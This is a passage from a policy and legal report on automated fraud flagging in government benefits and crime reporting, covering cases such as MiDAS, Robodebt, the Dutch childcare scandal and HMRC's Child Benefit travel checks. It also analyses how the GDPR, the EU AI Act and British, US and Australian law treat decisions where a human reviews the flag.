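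Suppose a welder earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and drew $300 a week in unemployment benefits for the other eight. Averaging his earnings over the quarter gives $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden earnings throughout his claim. His employer's weekly pay records would have shown that he earned nothing there in those eight weeks.

MiDAS sent people like him a questionnaire instead. Failing to return it, or picking certain multiple-choice answers, led to a finding of fraud, according to an appeal ruling on FindLaw. Software could then issue the notice and begin collecting the money. Staff could do some of this work, but the system could do it without them.

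Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation for a finding of fraud. An unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of that, since the claimant may have moved house. Yet once MiDAS made a finding of fraud, the claimant had to disprove it. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud detection in welfare, puts the penalties at 400%, so a claimant who received $2,400 in benefits would owe another $9,600.

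Gilman writes that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people without any human involvement and that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The 93% figure comes from a review, covered by Michigan Public (2016), of only some of the cases. In August 2017 the state finished reviewing all 62,784 cases in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. These cases involved 49,910 people, according to WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017).

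| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer at first, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The breakdown in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* implies about 44,000 reversals. Investigators may have caught some of the software's mistakes, or they may have received the stronger cases, but more than two in five of the findings they were involved in were still overturned on review.

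A reversal means only that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. Reviewers first asked whether the agency had overpaid the claimant and then whether the claimant had intended to deceive it, so some people may have owed money without having lied.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and has since left these decisions to trained staff, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). But it had not yet reviewed all the earlier automatic decisions. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, demanded that it do so after the first results came out in 2016, and claimants sued. A state court gave final approval to a class settlement only in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

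### Australia: a year's income in equal parts

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on the same kind of averaging over a longer period. The welfare agency, Centrelink, divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among 26 fortnights. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

Averaging annual income across fortnights works for someone with a steady salary. But if a student earned A$26,000 between July and December and then drew benefits from January to June, averaging gives her A$1,000 a fortnight all year. Her truthful reports of no income then look false for the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

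Centrelink could have asked a welfare recipient's employer for pay records, as its staff had often done before. Under Robodebt, it generally left the recipient to find old payslips or bank statements, sometimes for work done years earlier. If the recipient did not reply or could not find them, Centrelink could use an average of their reported income and demand repayment.

In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement for people who had received such demands. The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some may have been overpaid, but the government could not determine from an average who they were or how much they owed.

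Tribunals had rejected averaging in individual cases years before. The agency corrected those debts but kept using the method, so each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. In November 2019, in a test case brought with the help of legal aid lawyers, the government conceded that it had no valid basis for a debt calculated this way. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

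### The Netherlands: reviewers without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. An official who knew that nationality had raised a score could have recognised that nationality was not evidence of a false claim. Officials who did not know why a score was high had to look for something wrong in a file that they had been told was high-risk.

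Childcare claims are complicated, so an official who looks for a mistake will often find one. Even a small mistake could have severe consequences. Suppose a family received €15,000 towards childcare and had to pay €1,500 itself, but could prove only €1,300 of that. Under the administration's "all or nothing" approach, it could have to repay the whole €15,000, not an amount in proportion to the missing €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so an appeal offered little protection.

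Besides using the model, the administration investigated whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used, which also led to false accusations. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the administration for stopping the benefits of more than 200 families in one such case and leaving them without money while they tried to prove their claims.

Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents kept pursuing the matter. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and many more later applied for compensation. The total includes parents the model never selected, so it is not a count of the software's errors.

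### Britain: a flight out and no flight back

Britain pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who moves abroad usually loses the right to it, but the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, which holds airline passenger data, to identify claimants who seemed to have left the country.

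A missing return flight does not prove that someone has emigrated. The airline data shows who intended to fly, including people who cancelled. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family in the data had not travelled because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others flew out and came home by ferry or train. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for further enquiries.

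HMRC took this advice in its 2024 pilot. Experienced staff checked the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, and removed 527 of 4,183 cases, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC then suspended payment in the other 3,656 cases and asked the families for evidence. It eventually judged 61% of these families ineligible.

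Before the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff it had expected were not available, and it considered the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. The check takes judgement because a payroll record may be for a pension, or for a salary from a company that employs people abroad. Operational and policy staff made the change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal assessment of the risk.

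Two other changes made matters worse. The matching now covered absences over the previous five years instead of one, so it could flag parents for an absence that had ended before their child was born. HMRC noticed this change only after the rollout had begun. For travel to most European countries, HMRC also replaced its six-page letter with a 14-page one containing more than 70 questions. Families had a month to reply and could be asked for travel tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor.

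HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. A person was in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, since no payment would have stopped unless a person acted. But that person normally had only the travel match as evidence and had not checked whether the parent was at work in Britain.

Amsterdam abandoned its welfare screen after a pilot revealed bias. HMRC's pilot went well, but HMRC then rolled out a different process.

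#### How the mistake came to light

HMRC monitored how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible families. It noticed the problem around the middle of October, when calls from claimants had risen from 141 in the week of 8 September to more than 2,000 a week. Members of Parliament were also writing to HMRC, and The Detail and the Guardian were investigating. HMRC still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, its highest weekly total, before stopping at the end of the month.

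A small check could have revealed the problem earlier. HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September, before it increased the pace. When staff later ran a simplified payroll check on the 23,794 suspended claims, they cleared 22% of them. At that rate, they could have expected to find about 11 parents with jobs in Britain in a random sample of 50 early cases, which would have taken about a day to check at ten minutes each.

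#### How many families were eligible

In the latest official count, about 14,400 of the 23,800 families were eligible. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave this figure to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September, based on cases closed by 27 July. HMRC had found about 9,300 families ineligible and still had about 100 cases open.

Earlier figures differ. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported 17,048 restored payments in January 2026. After finding recording errors and correcting its data, HMRC gave a figure of 13,700 in March. The National Audit Office's press notice *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which apparently excludes the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the payroll check.

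The true number could be somewhat higher or lower than 14,400. From late October HMRC let families confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have accepted some ineligible people. It also ended payments to people who never replied, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible parents who missed the letter or found the form too daunting. The ineligible total has fallen by about 300 since March, as more people asked HMRC to reconsider.

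Northern Ireland had the worst results. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families there, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. Many people in Northern Ireland fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, so no airline records their return to the UK.

#### What the payroll check could have prevented

If HMRC had run the simplified version of the payroll check first, it would have cleared 5,327 claims but still suspended the other 18,467. By April, it had confirmed that 8,829 of those 18,467 claims (48%) were eligible. Even in the pilot, which used the payroll check, 39% of the families who lost their payments were entitled to them.

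HMRC's larger mistake was to stop payments before asking families for information. Since March 2026 it has given families at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. It has also restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic.

Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close under the new process were ineligible. That share may rise, because eligible families tend to answer first. In the 2025 rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% by the end of February. Even if half the families who receive a letter are eligible, most of them should now keep their payments while they reply.

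### Britain and Germany: reports nobody read

Wrongly accused people complain, and their complaints can eventually expose a bad system. But when an agency closes a report without reading it, the person who sent it may never find out.

Action Fraud was the national service for reporting fraud and cybercrime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland until Report Fraud replaced it in December 2025. Its reports went to a bureau run by the City of London Police, where software looked for links between them and scored them by how useful they seemed for an investigation. Staff concentrated on high-scoring reports, so a short report of a small loss could go unread, even if the same fraudster had cheated hundreds of others and the software had missed the connection.

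In 2019 the police inspectorate found that the bureau's security software had mistaken about 9,000 cybercrime reports for a threat and quarantined them, some since October 2018. The filter was looking for malicious code, and victims of cybercrime have good reason to include suspicious text in their reports. Regular checks of the quarantine folder would have shown that it was full of genuine reports. The victims had no way to tell that nobody had read them.

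The same force runs Report Fraud, which has new software and promises victims more information about their cases. That should help them discover when a report has stalled. The force would also need random audits to learn whether it was right to set low-scoring reports aside.

Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), part of the customs service, receives reports of suspicious transactions, mostly from banks, and decides which to pass to prosecutors and police. It received almost 300,000 in 2021. Software searches the reports for signs of the FIU's priority risks, and analysts study the reports that the software selects. The rest stay in a database, and the FIU may return to them if it receives new information about the same people.

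Prosecutors in Osnabrück began investigating in 2020 whether FIU staff had obstructed justice by failing to pass on reports, and in September 2021 they searched the federal finance and justice ministries. One report, from June 2018, concerned payments of more than €1 million to Africa that a bank had linked to possible arms and drug dealing and terrorism. According to the prosecutors, the FIU did not forward it, so the authorities had no chance to stop the payments. The prosecutors later closed the case without charges, and in 2023 parliament gave the FIU's selective method an explicit legal basis.

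Nobody can say how many useful reports remained in the database, because outcomes are known only for reports that were investigated (the selective labels problem). Banks rarely learn what happened to the reports they file, and prosecutors cannot ask about reports they don't know exist.

### What was missing in each case

Several of these agencies could truthfully say that people had worked on their cases. For each agency, the table shows the routine check it could have made and the position of the people involved.

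| Case | Routine check that would have helped | Position of the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Weekly pay records from the employer | The system could find fraud without them |
| Robodebt | Fortnightly pay records from the employer | The agency usually left the claimant to find the evidence |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Removing nationality from the risk score | Officials reviewed files without the reason for selection, under a rule that punished small mistakes |
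| British Child Benefit | Payroll records, checked before suspension | Staff suspended payments on a travel match alone |
| Action Fraud | A regular look at quarantined reports | Staff had too little time to read everything |
| German FIU | A random sample of reports the filter did not select | Analysts mostly saw what the filter selected |

A simple check would have prevented much of the harm in Michigan and Australia. Michigan also needed human judgement, because even a real overpayment does not prove that the claimant lied.

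The Dutch case is harder to fix with better data. Better records would have shown whether a family had paid its €1,500, but the official also needed to know why the file had been sent to her and to have the power to demand €200 instead of €15,000. Adding a second reviewer under the same rule would have increased the expense without changing the decision.

HMRC's staff were inexperienced and worked without a check. When the experienced staff did not arrive, HMRC could have opened fewer cases. Instead, it kept the number of cases the same and removed the step that needed skill. The National Audit Office now recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff a scheme as planned.

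In four of the six cases, the agency also shifted the work of investigation to the person under suspicion. This is efficient for the agency, because a letter costs little and it can close the case if no one replies. But the result then depends on whether the person opens their post, keeps old payslips and can fill in a form, none of which indicates honesty.

### Whether waiting would have cost more

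Agencies defend fast action by pointing out that fraud and delay also do harm. HMRC had a reasonable case for using travel data. It estimates Child Benefit's losses to fraud and error at £270 million in 2024-25, and the savings from the 2025 rollout at about £60 million. It also argued that the scheme would affect fewer than 1% of families, whereas the alternative was to ask all of them to confirm their eligibility regularly.

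That supports sending the letters, but it does not justify stopping payment first, which HMRC defended by citing the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims. Paying all 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would have cost about £1.6 million, less than 3% of the £60 million, and HMRC could have tried to recover some of it afterwards. This estimate uses the 2026-27 Child Benefit rates of £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. At those rates, the average family on the benefit, with 1.7 children, receives about £40 a week, or £171 a month.

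To avoid that cost, HMRC interrupted payments to 14,400 eligible families. It had confirmed about 12,800 of them as eligible by the end of December, so roughly 1,600 waited into 2026. HMRC cannot say how long the average family went without payments. A family with two children would miss about £270 in six weeks. HMRC paid the arrears, but too late to help with household expenses in October.

The 22,500 calls HMRC handled are probably a better sign of the trouble the scheme caused than the low levels of complaints and compensation that HMRC points to. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. But to receive compensation, a family has to know about it and show a loss or distress, and these families had just spent weeks proving something else to the same agency.

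The calls also weaken the argument that HMRC saved effort by dropping the payroll check. If checking each of the 23,794 claims had taken ten minutes, staff would have needed about 4,000 hours. If each call also took ten minutes, HMRC spent about 3,750 hours on the phone, not counting the letters, the late payroll checks and the apologies. The ten-minute figures are guesses, but the two tasks are of similar size.

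The savings may also be less certain than they look. HMRC based its £60 million on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each, which equals three years of payments to an average family. Much of the total is therefore probably money that HMRC assumes it would otherwise have kept paying. Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast for its first five years. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is again considering a longer period for the travel data, this time with safeguards for children born after the absence.

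Delay was an even weaker excuse for skipping investigation in Michigan and Australia, because MiDAS and Robodebt mostly looked for overpayments the agencies had already made. Once a claim had ended, spending another month asking an employer for pay records would not have increased the loss.

Michigan's agency had a better defense during the pandemic, when it was criticized for the opposite problem. State auditors found failings in how it had handled fraud, and it replied that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush money to people in need, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). Gilman cites GAO's estimate that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits nationally, or 11% to 15% of the total.

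But criminals using stolen identities committed much of that fraud, and a tool like MiDAS would not have stopped them. An agency has to catch a false identity before the first payment, because afterwards it doesn't know whom to pursue. Briefly holding payment while claimants prove who they are can be worthwhile, provided they can reach the agency by phone.

The argument from delay is strongest for reports of fraud and money laundering, because a fraudster can move the money within hours. It counts against leaving reports in a queue as well as against reading them all slowly. At 20 minutes per report, a first reading of the FIU's 300,000 reports would occupy about 61 analysts for a year, a large but feasible team for an agency with several hundred staff. Tracing the payments behind each report would take far longer, so the FIU has good reason to filter. Two analysts could still audit a random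 sample of about 10,000 unselected reports a year.

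## What the law requires of the human decision

A court can treat a fraud flag as an automated decision if payments nearly always stop because of it, even if the agency calls the flag a reason to investigate. Data protection law gives people extra rights against automated decisions, but these rights don't apply if the agency can show that a person decided.

### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Stopping a person's benefit clearly has such an effect, but it is less clear whether the software or the official made the decision.

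The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed that question in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the information, it told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the data it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

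The judges disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a determining role in whether banks granted a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If calculating the score were not a decision, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

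The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects. A public agency that wants to automate such decisions will usually need a law that authorises them and includes safeguards, such as the person's rights to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose such a law can serve. Dutch law, for example, allows some automated decisions for public tasks, but not if they are based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

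### An official who nearly always agrees

In SCHUFA, one company produced the credit score and another used it. In a benefits office, the same agency usually produces the flag and makes the decision, so it can explain both. That weakens one of the Court's reasons, but not its point about the score's influence on the decision. If officials stop payment whenever the software raises a flag, the flag plays much the same role as the credit score.

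A high rate of agreement doesn't prove this by itself, since careful officials would also uphold nearly every flag if almost all of them were correct. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the ruling depended on a finding about how lenders used the score. A court would need similar facts about the benefits office, such as how often the flags are correct, which files officials opened, and how long they kept them open.

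Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human step. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The effect of the flag matters too. If the flag only prompts a letter asking for a payslip, the agency has a good argument that it has not yet made a significant decision. The argument fails if the agency suspends payment on the day it sends the letter.

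### Police decisions

When police process personal data to investigate crime, Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. The police may delay or withhold some information to protect an investigation.

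The Dutch web-shop checker fits these rules fairly well as long as an analyst confirms each verdict and a colleague reviews it before the police request a takedown. If both merely accepted the software's advice, a court could apply the reasoning in SCHUFA to the directive's similar wording. But the directive protects people, so a trader who runs a shop in his own name has a stronger claim under it than a limited company.

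A welfare office that investigates overpayments normally remains under the GDPR. If it also has powers to investigate crimes, the applicable law can depend on which power it is using.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates both the software and how agencies use it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of that category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler then investigates, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension.

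The guidelines are a consultation draft, but they show how the Commission reads the law:

| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit claims for fraud | Yes |
| Ranking claims for income support by priority | Yes |
| Choosing which office should assess a claim | No |
| Summarising medical reports that the case handler still reviews | Normally exempt |
| Police profiling of people to find suspects | Yes |
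| Non-punitive compliance checks by a tax authority | Not under the law-enforcement category |
| Administrative analysis by a financial intelligence unit | Not under the law-enforcement category |

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but it applies to the entry on credit scoring, not to the one on public benefits (SpringLex, 2024).

An agency also cannot avoid these duties by splitting a system into parts that look harmless on their own. If a summariser, a risk model and an AI agent together influence benefits decisions, the European Commission would assess them in combination.

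The web-shop checker is a harder case. It evaluates shops, not people, which suggests it is not high-risk. But it could count as profiling if it began to use a trader's personal history to judge whether the trader was likely to be a fraudster. The intake tool does not judge whether complainants are telling the truth, so it should also fall outside the category for software that evaluates the reliability of evidence.

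More fundamentally, the AI Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. Robodebt used such a rule, dividing annual income by 26, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, whether or not it uses AI.

#### What the reviewer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. Providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, must enable reviewers to:

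- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Two people must separately confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, not for benefit flags.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the agency that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and generally to keep its logs for at least six months. The logs could help a claimant's lawyer if they record what the official opened before upholding a flag.

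*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility between providers and users as asymmetric. In a benefits office, for example, the software company can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the agency decides how much time the official has to act on it.

#### Why the duties do not apply yet

These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for benefit and law-enforcement systems.

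Older systems may have longer to comply. Under the pre-amendment text on activeMind.legal's *Article 111* page, high-risk systems intended for public authorities had until August 2030 if they were already in use when the duties began and their design did not change significantly.

The postponement does not affect the GDPR or the police directive. A claimant whose payment stops today because of a flag can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the AI Act does not yet cover the official's training and support.

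### Britain: automation with safeguards

Britain has moved away from the EU's prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. Significant decisions can now be fully automated in most cases, provided the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these limits could apply to decisions on many disability claims.

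Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer should spend or what to read, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Similar provisions apply to the police, who can postpone some safeguards to protect an investigation if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

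Since the Social Security Act 1998, benefits law has allowed a computer to make decisions for which an official is responsible.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, which became law in December 2025, created the bank-account checks described at the start of this report. DWP has promised not to decide entitlement on the bank's information alone, but that promise is in its code of practice, which ministers can revise more easily than an Act.

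The same Act lets DWP recover debts directly from some people's bank accounts, but it must first notify the account holder and consider any objections. Claimants have weaker protection when DWP suspends a benefit, because it can do so as soon as a question about entitlement arises. For someone living on that benefit, losing the next payment may be as serious as losing money already in the bank.

### The United States: verification before suspension

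Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, someone's rights or access to government services. As in SCHUFA, the test is how much the output influences the decision.

For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who work with it, and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt these practices, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them in writing. A later administration can also replace the memorandum without Congress, because it is an executive branch instruction.

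The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 protects benefit claimants more directly. Under the Act, an agency generally cannot suspend or reduce a federal benefit because of a covered computer match until it has independently verified the information. It must also notify the person and give them time to contest the finding, usually 30 days unless the programme has its own period. The Department of Labor's rule for unemployment insurance follows the same approach.

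The 1988 law applies whether or not the software uses AI. It has exceptions and does not cover some matches, such as those a state carries out entirely with its own records. Where it applies, the agency has to verify the information, so a signature alone is not enough.

### Australia since Robodebt

Australia has legislated on only part of the problem. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with clear explanations and routes to review, and a body to monitor those decisions. The government consulted on such a framework from November 2024 to January 2025 but had not enacted one by the end of 2025.

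A privacy law passed in December 2024 requires organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The duty also covers software that does something substantially and directly related to a decision, so it can apply to software that only flags cases for an official to review. But a claimant would have to find the policy, which would describe types of decisions without explaining the one in her case.

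Australian social security law lets a computer make decisions under the control of the head of the department. Those decisions still need a lawful basis, and income averaging did not provide one for the debts raised under Robodebt.

### What each rule demands of the reviewer

The earlier evidence suggests that a reviewer needs authority, independent evidence, competence and time. The rules cover the first three unevenly and barely address time.

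| Rule | Authority to change the outcome | Access to evidence | Competence | Time for the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Required | All relevant data | Required | No minimum |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required | Must understand the output | Required, with training | No minimum, but "necessary support" |
| British data law | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful" | No minimum |
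| US memorandum M-25-21 | Human intervention required | No specific rule | Training required | No minimum |
| US matching law | No specific rule | Independent verification | No specific rule | No minimum, but a waiting period for the claimant |
| Australian privacy law | None | None | None | None |

Lawmakers have a good reason not to set how many minutes a review must take, because an official can compare two dates in seconds but may need days to find out who owns the money in an account. An agency could still give reviewers enough time to obtain the evidence each case requires, and a regulator could check whether it does.

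The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button, while the planted test cases described earlier would show whether officials press it when they should.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

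A claimant can challenge a decision only if she knows about it and understands the reason. She learns almost nothing if she is told "Our checks found a discrepancy", but she knows which document to look for if she is told "Payroll records show that Northgate Warehouse paid you on 3 May".

Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in another credit case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that the company must explain intelligibly how the system used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

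The AI Act will add a duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and will give those significantly affected a right to an explanation of the system's role. The police have their own disclosure rules, because telling a suspected fraudster which factor exposed him could help him evade detection next time.

These rights help with an appeal, but an appeal comes too late to prevent the first missed payment. In Britain, a claimant can't normally appeal against a suspension. She has to wait for a decision on her entitlement and ask DWP to reconsider it before she can go to a tribunal. In the meantime she can complain or seek judicial review, though few people without a lawyer will manage judicial review.

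Many people won't appeal even when they can. Suppose an agency wrongly suspends payments to 1,000 people. If a quarter of them appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 200 cases, after a delay. If officials had reviewed the cases before suspending payments and cleared 70% of them, 700 people would never have lost a payment. These figures are invented, but appeals would help more people than prior review only if far more people appealed.

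The US Supreme Court has considered when a hearing can wait until after benefits end. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required a hearing before officials ended welfare payments, because a person who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to end disability benefits before a full hearing, because those benefits did not depend on financial need and the Court thought medical reports made mistakes less likely.

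*Mathews* is the best legal argument for relying on appeals, but it gives limited support to suspending a benefit because of a flag. The claimant in that case had seen the agency's reasons and could reply in writing before his payments stopped. The Court also told judges to weigh the government's interests, including cost, against what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards. If most flagged people are honest, the risk of error is high, and a phone call before suspension may cost very little.

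### A thirty-second review

Suppose a man receives a benefit for people on low incomes. Software compares benefit records with payroll data and finds that a warehouse paid him last month. An official sees his name, the employer and the amount. She can reject the match, but cannot open the payroll record or his messages to the agency. After 30 seconds, she suspends his benefit.

The money was holiday pay from a job he had already told the agency he had left. The next day he got a letter asking for evidence within two weeks.

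In the EU, the agency would argue that a person made the decision, since the official could have rejected the match. But she had no evidence of her own and no time to get any. If officials almost always suspend payment after such matches, a court could well find that the match itself was the decision. The agency would then need a law that authorises automated suspensions, as well as the required safeguards. It may not have provided those safeguards if it had assumed that the official's click made them unnecessary.

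The AI Act may not help him, because a fixed comparison of two databases is probably not AI. If a trained model had selected him, the system would be high-risk from December 2027. The agency would then have to show that the official had the support she needed, and a reject button would not be enough.

In Britain, a court would ask whether her involvement was meaningful. If it was not, the suspension could still be lawful, but the man would be entitled to an explanation and a proper human review. If the agency persuaded the court that her 30-second review was meaningful, he would lose those safeguards, so a superficial review could leave him worse off than none.

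The US matching law is the clearest on this question. If it covers the match, the agency broke the law by stopping payment before verifying the information and giving him a chance to respond. The official's opinion of the match makes no difference, because she checked nothing outside it.

In Australia, the lack of human judgement would not by itself make the suspension unlawful. The man could ask for a review and argue that one payment from a former employer did not show that he was still working. The new privacy rule might help him learn that the agency uses automated matching, but it would not restore his benefit.

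The agency could fix most of this without a new law. If the official could open the payroll record and the man's messages, she might see within five minutes that he had left the job before the payment. If the dates were still unclear, she could ask him about them and keep paying him while she waited for his reply. Thirty seconds might be enough to check whether two identity numbers match, but not to find out why a former employer paid him.
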